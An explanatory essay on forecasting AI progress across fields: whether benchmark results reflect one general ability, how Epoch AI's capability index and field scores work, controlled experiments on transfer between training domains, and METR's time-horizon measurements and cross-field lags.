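Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. Even that isn't conclusive, because they might buy data for one industry and find that it helps in others.

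A middle position comes from an old dispute about human intelligence. Krakauer recounts how Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlapping skills could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills and every test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share 25 skills on average, so their scores correlate at 25/50, or 0.5, even though nobody has a general ability.

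If AI models are like this, progress in one field carries over only partly to others. Better memory for long documents, for example, would help with law and history but do little for arithmetic. A forecaster would have to work out which skills a field shares with the fields that are improving, and the size of the first component doesn't show this.

### Removing the effect of time

Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and those two would rank in the same order on almost any test.

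An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose coding and law depend on completely separate abilities, and developers raise each by ten points a year through separate work. Individual models land above or below the two trends by chance, with a standard deviation of five points, and a model's luck in coding has nothing to do with its luck in law. The correlation between the two fields is then

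V / (V + 25), where V = (10 × years covered)² / 12

The correlation is 0.84 for models released evenly over four years, but only 0.08 for models released within the same six months. The four-year correlation is high even though nothing learned in coding helps with law, so we can't use correlations across years to tell a deep world from a contingent one.

One remedy is to subtract from every score the part that release date predicts. When Zhu did this, the leading dimension's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. In both analyses, release date leaves a good deal of the correlation between benchmarks unexplained. The adjustment may also remove too much, because in a deep world the shared ability does rise over time, and subtracting the trend discards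 that rise.

The other remedy is to compare only models released at about the same time. Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, but this is hard to establish with so few models. Even with random scores for seven models on five tests, the first component explains more than 58% of the variance about one time in twenty.

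The high same-period figures are evidence against the simplest contingent world, in which each model's strengths are independent once time is accounted for, but not against one in which some developers are much richer than others. Suppose two companies release models in the same month, and one has ten times the other's budget. The richer company's model will probably be better at everything, either because more computing power raised a shared ability or because the company paid for more work in every field.

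Model size raises a similar problem. According to Zhu's summary of Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation between tests on a public leaderboard of open models was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. If bigger models are better at everything, that is a reason to expect broad gains from the next increase in size, but it doesn't show that training in one field would help another.

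It would be most useful to compare models with similar release dates and budgets whose developers had different priorities. If a company put unusual effort into coding and its models also did unusually well in law, that would suggest that gains in coding transfer to law. Outsiders seldom know enough about budgets and training data to be sure, so training experiments are better evidence.

Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer could have trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability, as they should in a deep world. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what models saw in training, a problem Cotra raised about transfer tests. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make general capability look less general than it is.

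### Scoring a model in one field

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* measures how far a model's ability in one field departs from its general capability. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculates each model's capability using only the field's benchmarks.

Suppose a model with a general score of 155 is tested on several mathematics benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts 38% on each, but the model gets 50%. The formula predicts 50% for a model at 160, so this model's mathematics score is 160. Its mathematics score is five points above its general score, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

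Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a lasting pattern in the gaps between Claude models' field scores and general scores, which would be mostly noise if a single ability governed performance in every field. Claude models have scored higher in software engineering than their general scores predict in most generations, including recent ones. They have scored lower in mathematics, though that gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. The software lead fits a developer's deliberate focus. The mathematics gap may be shrinking because Anthropic worked harder on mathematics or because its other work started to carry over.

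"Underperforms" here means relative to the model's general score. That score is a kind of average over its fields, so a model that is above its average in software has to be below it somewhere else. The mathematics gap therefore doesn't show that work on software harmed mathematics. The general index also includes the software and mathematics benchmarks, which pulls the general score towards the field score and makes the gap look smaller.

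The method can reveal a one-off jump but can't compare how fast two fields improve over many years. Suppose models have been improving at mathematics twice as fast as at everything else. Scores on a mathematics benchmark then climb from 27% to 73% while general capability rises by 10 points instead of the usual 20. The general index therefore gives the benchmark a steeper slope, 0.2 instead of 0.1. Converting the scores back with that slope gives a 10-point rise in mathematics, the same as in general capability, so the result doesn't show that mathematics improved faster.

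A sudden departure by one model is still visible because the slope reflects all the models. Suppose other models with a general score of 160 get 50% on that benchmark, and a new model with the same general score gets 90%. The new model's mathematics score would then be 171. But if every later model made the same gain, recalculating the index might absorb part of it.

For the same reason, the method can't show that a whole field is behind. If every model is poor at contract law, the method rates contract-law benchmarks as difficult, and no model's score on them looks low for its general capability. The field scores compare AI models with one another, so they are good for finding a developer's specialities, but they don't measure how hard the work is for people. To compare long-term rates of progress across fields, a forecaster needs a measure that the general index hasn't already rescaled,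 such as how long tasks take people.

### How many dimensions there are

The usual way to count dimensions is to generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the components that are larger than chance would normally produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) both used this test, and they got different counts:

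| Analysis | Share of variance in the largest dimension | Dimensions larger than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About half | One, with a second on the borderline |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Almost 70% | Up to three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 75% | One |
| Zhu | 79% | One |
| Krakauer | 90% | One |

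The choice of models and benchmarks, the handling of missing scores, and the rule for counting dimensions each explain some of this. Epoch AI, for example, filled in missing scores from the most similar models. Zhu describes an earlier study by Maimon and colleagues that used a more permissive counting rule and found eight dimensions in 60 models.

Zhu also used prediction to estimate how many dimensions the data had. Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to resemble paid professional work or work with tools. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The usual test found only one dimension, but a model with three dimensions predicted the hidden scores better than a model with one. The gain was small, about 4% of the variance, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. A single number is nearly enough for a rough forecast,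 though it leaves out some real information.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion after comparing six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The best overall had a general dimension plus a separate one for each benchmark. It scored 0.95 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in unseen data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A general dimension alone scored 0.90. Separate dimensions with no general one also scored 0.95, but they couldn't explain why results on different benchmarks rise together. Many of the models were variants of the same few originals, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

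Some of the structure that appears after removing the general component is an artifact of the arithmetic. Krakauer found that most pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But subtracting a shared average makes the remainders sum to zero. With five equally related benchmarks, this alone produces correlations of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even if gains in one skill never weaken another, so Krakauer's average is not evidence of a trade-off. Individual pairs did differ a lot from −0.25, so there may be real clusters, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science.

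A single dimension of capability is much less convincing when people are included in the comparison. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. An extension of the index uses four axes to separate abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than one axis does, but the data are too sparse to determine the number of axes on their own. Only 6% of the table has entries, and repeated runs settled on different axes until the designers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything.

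The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, objects to the whole approach because component analysis can only find abilities that vary among the models tested. If every model can spell, spelling won't appear as a dimension, and neither will an ability that every model lacks. This is a serious problem for forecasting a neglected field. If all current models fail at the field's tasks, those tasks contribute nothing to the general component, so a first component that explains 90% of the variance doesn't show that the field will improve with the rest.

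ADeLe, the team's own system, uses 18 capabilities that the researchers defined in advance, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. It rates how much of each capability a question requires, estimates each model's level, and predicts success by comparing the two. On kinds of task that the system hadn't seen, its accuracy for 15 models ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. This helps in a field with few test results, because a forecaster can rate the field's tasks without waiting for models to attempt them. However, all 15 models predate spring 2025, and defining 18 capabilities doesn't show that developers can raise one without raising the others.

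We can't tell from any of these counts whether we are in the deep or the contingent world. Separate abilities look like one dimension if developers always improve them together, and a model whose abilities vary along several dimensions may still carry skills from one field to another.

### Whether the points mean anything

Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear. Its *FAQ* says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean that the time horizon grows roughly sevenfold each year.

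We can't tell from benchmark scores which chart gives the truer picture of ability, because replacing each capability C with 2^(C/5) and changing the formula to match would give exactly the same predicted scores. The equal spacing of the points comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose and the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of that shape. Claims such as "this model is twice as big an advance as the last one" therefore depend on a convention.

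Some of the index's acceleration may also reflect a change in the mix of benchmarks, because many of those that appeared around 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The ADeLe Team makes the broader complaint that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the table, and those change every few months. A highly specialised system can also get a low general score while being excellent in its own field.

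Measuring jumps in units of time avoids part of this problem. If a new model reaches a level that the trend would have reached five months later, it is five months ahead whether the chart shows C or 2^(C/5), as long as the forecaster converts the trend line to the same scale. The answer changes only if the forecaster fits a new straight line after changing the scale. That is why Claude Opus 4.5's lead looked much larger in minutes than on a logarithmic scale. The disagreement was about how the trend would continue, which a forecaster can check against later models.

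## Testing whether training in one field improves another

Training experiments can test what correlations between finished models leave open, because the researchers choose what each model trains on.

Suppose they want to know whether training on mathematics improves legal reasoning. They make three copies of one model and train one on mathematics, one on law, and one on ordinary chat as a control. Each copy gets the same amount of computing power, then takes a law exam that none of them has seen. The invented scores are:

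| Training | Score on the law exam |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40 |
| Chat | 46 |
| Mathematics | 52 |
| Law | 64 |

It is tempting to credit mathematics with 12 points, but the chat copy gained 6 without any mathematics. Only the other 6 points are transfer. Training on law was worth 18 points more than training on chat, so mathematics did a third as much good as law itself:

share transferred = (52 − 46) ÷ (64 − 46) = 1/3

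A share of 1 would mean that training on mathematics problems is as useful as training on law problems for passing a law exam. A share of 0 would mean it is no better than training on chat, and a negative share would mean it is worse.

### What can pass for transfer

Many published studies have no control copy and compare the trained model only with the original. Several other things can then look like transfer.

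The training data may overlap with the test. A mathematics training set might include compound-interest problems that also appear in a finance exam, so the model would have practised finance without anyone intending it.

Shared formats can also have a large effect. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after it copied worked examples, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. But the original score was low largely because the model ignored the template that the marking program needed. The worked examples taught it that template, so an unknown part of the first 42-point gain came from learning the format rather than from better mathematics.

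A model may also learn to follow instructions better, for example by answering the question asked and then stopping. This real improvement can raise scores in every field, but it mostly happens once, and the finished models that forecasters care about already have it. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the next advance in mathematics will help with law.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

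An early way to measure transfer was to ask how much data from the target field it replaces. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied transfer from ordinary text to the programming language Python. They trained some models only on Python and others on text first. Then they calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, without the text, to predict unseen Python equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple formula when Python data was scarce:

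D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. Fitting the results for transfer from text to Python gives k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

According to the formula, training on text helped the model as much as training on about 475 times as much Python as it received. The measured curve for this model gives a figure nearer 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide.

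Making the model ten times larger multiplies the effective data transferred by 2.4. Using ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5, so the ratio of transferred to actual data falls from 475 to about 72. Transfer therefore matters most in fields with little data of their own. Pretraining on text even made the smallest models, with about a million parameters, perform worse once they had more than 100 million characters of Python.

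Training transfers more between closely related fields. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, pretraining in the same example was worth about 545 million characters of Python, nearly four times as much as pretraining on text alone. Hernandez and colleagues were a little surprised that other code didn't help more.

The researchers also checked whether Python already in the web text explained the result. Their larger text-trained models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so the researchers mixed in that much. If Python already in the text had caused the original result, the effective amount should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, which implies that the original text contained much less than 0.3% Python and that most of the effect was transfer.

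*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which puts a limit on what pretraining can do:

loss = (G + A × p^(−a)) × f^(−b) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of data from the target field, and the other letters are fitted numbers. More pretraining shrinks the A term but does not change G, so it can multiply the value of the field's own data by at most ((A + G)/G)^(1/b). With invented values of A = 3, G = 1 and b = 0.5, the limit is 16. A field with a small G can keep benefiting from general pretraining for a long time, while one with a large G needs its own data.

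Both formulas are about learning to predict text or code. Hernandez and colleagues didn't know whether theirs would apply to reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on the same set of mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded a copy for each correct final answer. Supervised fine-tuning trained a copy to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model.

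Both methods improved the model's mathematics, raising its score on MATH-500 from 60.4% to 87.8% with reinforcement learning and to 85.0% with fine-tuning on long solutions. Both also raised its score in graduate-level science by more than 13 points. But they had different effects on programming and instruction following. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, reinforcement learning barely changed the score, from 69.2% to 70.0%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 42.3%.

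These results suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes a model better at most things. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, then trained the same Qwen model on 48,000 problems from the same mathematics collection, along with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table compares the changes after reinforcement learning, in percentage points:

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
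|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench, planning | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HaluEval, spotting made-up claims | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Huan and colleagues measured the original Qwen model at 10.7% on the planning benchmark ACPBench, while Cheng and colleagues measured it at 54.3%. Both groups measured about 66% after training. Most of the apparent 55-point gain in Huan and colleagues' results must therefore come from how they ran the test, perhaps because the original model didn't answer in the expected form.

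Gains in programming and science appeared in both Qwen studies but were smaller in the second, where the gains on HaluEval and IFEval became losses. Gemma is less informative because its mathematics hardly improved, leaving little to transfer. Its developers had also already trained it to follow instructions, so it had less room to improve there. But on a test of software tool use, Gemma gained 9 points while Qwen lost 8, so training on the same mathematics problems can help one model and hurt another.

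Cheng and colleagues also added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics, keeping the number of training steps the same. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, training on mathematics alone had raised Qwen's score by 2.6 points, from 21.0% to 23.6%. Adding the programming problems raised it by another 6.6 points, to 30.2%, though the test problems came from the same collection as the practice problems. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems came from elsewhere, mathematics alone raised the score by 5.9 points and adding the programming problems raised it by only another 1.4.

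### Why the same training can help and hurt

Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after the mathematics training, using 16 answers to each question from each version. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the later answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions in a text. After training, 11 of the 16 answers used a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list.

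One explanation of transfer is that training changes which strategies the model prefers. For example, a model might approach a certain kind of question by listing cases 20% of the time, working backwards 30% of the time, and relying on its first impression 50% of the time. Mathematics training rewards the first two strategies and suppresses the third. In an idealised version of this explanation, the third disappears and the first two rise to 40% and 60%, keeping their ratio. The model is then twice as likely to correctly answer a planning question that requires listing cases, but it can no longer answer a question about tone that depends on a first impression.

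This explanation fits the mixture of gains and losses without assuming a single shared ability. A forecaster can apply it by checking whether good work in the target field uses the same strategies as mathematics.

Training a model to imitate worked solutions is riskier because it rewards only the strategy in the example. After fine-tuning, Gemma did worse on every test outside mathematics. Some scores fell to exactly zero, which looks more like a failure to give a readable answer than a loss of all knowledge.

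### Evidence for little transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields the models had trained in and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. Some models changed far more than the average, including a seven-billion-parameter coding model that gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere.

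Those 18 models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment close to the ideal design. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote out its reasoning and trained three copies with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on other subjects that require reasoning from knowledge. The researchers removed problems that overlapped with the tests. Because the sets were the same size, each copy could serve as a control for the others.

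Hu and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics improved its programming, and vice versa, but training on either did not reliably improve its performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on those other subjects did improve mathematics and programming. The pattern held when they changed the training algorithm, trained for longer or started from a different model. They conclude that transfer depends on whether two fields call for similar reasoning.

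Some of the difference from Huan and colleagues' results may come from the starting model, which already reasoned at length and so had made the easy gains from learning to think before answering. Forecasters should give more weight to tests that start from such a model, because today's leading models have made those gains too.

Other results on mathematics training conflict, even for closely related skills. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised average puzzle scores from 9% to 24% but made models worse at programming. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), mathematics training slightly improved performance in programming and science, but larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

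### Whether the field of training matters

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides the best argument against attributing these gains to transfer from mathematics. It compares reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on chat, where a separate model scores the answers. Chat training, which corresponds to the control copy in the law example, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did. Much of the gain must therefore be something that almost any training brings out.

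The reverse didn't hold. Rewarding only checkable answers soon stopped improving performance on open-ended tasks. Getting better at those tasks required having a model score the answers, and the gains grew as the training questions became more open-ended. Fields without automatic checks may therefore gain only a little from training in fields that have them.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning mainly draws out what a model has already learned in pretraining. Mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved substantially when models trained on other fields. Fields with less pretraining data were hard to improve without training on them directly.

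Some of the most striking cases of apparent transfer come from puzzles and games. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model whose later training used only constraint puzzles. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The puzzles contained no mathematics, although the model's pretraining data would have included plenty. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra performance by 21.8% even though the model remained poor at the games. Skills that transfer from games should presumably show up in games first, so part of the gain here, too, may come from general improvements in answering.

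### Robots and videos of people

Transfer may also depend on how varied a model's earlier training was. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They wanted to know when a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, can learn from videos of people.

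They filmed people for three to five hours per task, tracked their hands, and treated the recordings as data from one more kind of robot. Each task included something that appeared only in the human videos. These are the results for the company's fully pretrained model:

| Task | Shown only in human videos | Robot data only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
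| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

To test whether variety in pretraining mattered, the researchers repeated the comparison from six starting points. One had no robot pretraining. Four were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scenes and tasks, and the last added data from other kinds of robot. From each starting point, they trained one model with the human videos and one without.

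The human videos didn't help at 0% or 25%, but they helped substantially at 75% and 100%, and more still with the other robots included. For the dresser, the videos didn't help up to 50% and may have done harm. On the egg task, more varied pretraining did little for the model that had only robot data, but it made the human videos much more useful. The variety was improving the model's ability to learn from a new source, which didn't show in its ordinary scores.

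Kareer and colleagues write that transfer emerges past "a critical threshold", and Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) likens it to emergent abilities in language models. But the paper's appendix describes a clear upward trend on all four tasks, and the data are too limited to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise. They cover only six levels, with 20 to 40 trials for each result. For a pass-or-fail task with 30 trials per model and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 13 points. A real gain of ten points at the 25% level could easily have gone unnoticed, which would make a gradual rise look like a threshold.

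More varied pretraining also meant more pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity. And the videos showed people doing the robot's task, so the transfer was from one kind of body to another, which is a smaller step than transfer from mathematics to law. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the language-model experiments, because most of them train on only one or two fields, and training on hundreds might make transfer much stronger.

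### Tasks that developers haven't targeted

Only developers can run controlled experiments on the leading models. Outsiders have to rely instead on the unusual-benchmark test that Epoch AI's Greg Burnham suggested. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* comes close to such a test. Earthborne Rangers is a board game about exploring a wilderness, and it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. It is played with cards and requires very little spatial reasoning, so weak image recognition shouldn't be the main obstacle.

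A model normally plays the opening part of the game ten times and may keep notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. The benchmark therefore tests both how well a model plays an unfamiliar game and whether it improves with practice.

Epoch AI initially found that models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 plays of a board game, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, July 2026). A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed one later helped more. Epoch AI took this as evidence that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

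That finding was out of date within three months. An October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without finding its full potential, but the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card so that one trick wouldn't decide the result. It now reports that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

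Practice has also started to help. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. Outside auditors had warned in July that the note-taking setup held models back, so the early flat scores may have understated what the models could learn.

Such a fast rise in an obscure game suggests a shared ability, but training on similar tasks could also explain it. Models have also improved rapidly at Slay the Spire, a much better-known card game, going from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting within months. Developers may have been training on card games, or on long tasks that require good notes. Either would help with Earthborne Rangers even if no one trained on it.

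Nobody outside a laboratory can rule out that a model has practised on the tasks used to test it, or on similar ones. Developers keep their training data secret and spend billions of dollars on it. Even searching the data for a game's name wouldn't settle the question, because practice on a similar task can teach the same skills. Publishing a benchmark also gives developers a reason to train for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than people to complete levels in a set of unfamiliar games, but ARC-AGI is prominent enough that developers have good reason to train models on games of that kind.

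Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) relies on secrecy instead. It tests whether models can find the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, but Epoch AI has not revealed which game or published any positions. That makes it harder to prepare for the benchmark, though the models' training data probably includes a good deal about the original game.

### Reading the results

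Each pattern of results points to a different explanation:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics training beats equal training on chat in law, medicine and planning, for several base models | A shared ability |
| Mathematics and chat training help about equally | Training brings out abilities the model already had |
| Mathematics helps programming but not law | The first two fields share some skills |
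| A little law training beats a great deal of mathematics training on a law exam | Mostly separate abilities |
| Scores on an untargeted task rise with general capability | A shared ability, unless developers trained on something similar |
| Scores on an untargeted task stay flat while general capability rises | Separate abilities, unless the test held the models back |

The controlled studies of reinforcement learning mostly fit the second and third rows. They give forecasters some reason to expect a leap in mathematics to help with programming, but much less reason to expect it to help with law. Pretraining seems to carry over more widely, since pretraining even on English text improved models' Python as much as a large amount of extra Python data would have. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones and from training runs that cover few fields.

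The most useful experiment not yet run would vary the number of fields a model is trained on. Researchers could train copies of a model on 1, 5, 25 and 100 fields with the same total computing power, then test them all on a field left out of every run. If the score on that field stayed level, each new field would need its own training. If it rose steadily, broad training would help predictably, and if it jumped after a certain number of fields, forecasters would have direct evidence of a threshold for transfer.

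## Estimating whether a field will lag behind or move ahead

Until somebody runs that experiment, forecasters can measure how far apart fields already are. General capability scores can't do this, because they count a field where every model struggles as difficult rather than behind. They also rank models without showing how much better one is than another, a complaint that *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes about benchmarks in general. The time horizon is meant to solve both problems by using the time people need for a task as the unit in every field.

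### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to spot the shell script in a list of four file names, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then tried each task about eight times.

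Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β is how sharply success falls with length. With β = 0.6, a typical value on METR's tasks, a model with a two-hour horizon should complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but that both doubled about every seven months.

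A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

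Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimated horizon together. That is reassuring for a forecaster following one field, but it doesn't help with comparing two fields, since each has its own tasks and one set may be easier.

### METR's comparison of fields in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Only overall scores were available for several of them, so METR assumed β = 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce each score. It also had to estimate how long many of the tasks take humans. For example, it divided the three hours contestants get among a set of contest mathematics problems. METR warned that any single result was noisy.

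| Field | Examples of benchmarks | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | GPQA, MATH, LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Records from Tesla's driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Video understanding | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

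OSWorld and WebArena test computer use, which means operating ordinary programs and websites. METR judged computer use to be about two years behind the top group, though improving about as fast. It found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

The method fails on questions about video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about an hour-long film may depend on only two moments, and a person can skip to them. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison when length has too little effect on success.

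### Figures from 2026

In software, the tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. With the new set, the doubling time for models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the mix of tasks had changed. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

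METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

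OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in real work, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The next table combines OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work with further figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are much narrower in scope than others.

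| Work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents complete alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

All of this variation occurs within one profession at one company. A single forecast for "AI research" would hide a wider spread than many forecasts try to predict.

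### Turning a gap into a lag

A gap between two horizons becomes a lag when the forecaster counts how many doublings it contains:

lag = log₂(gap) × doubling time

METR's gap for computer use was 40-fold to 100-fold:

| Gap | Doublings | Lag at four months a doubling | Lag at seven months a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 5.3 | 21 months | 37 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

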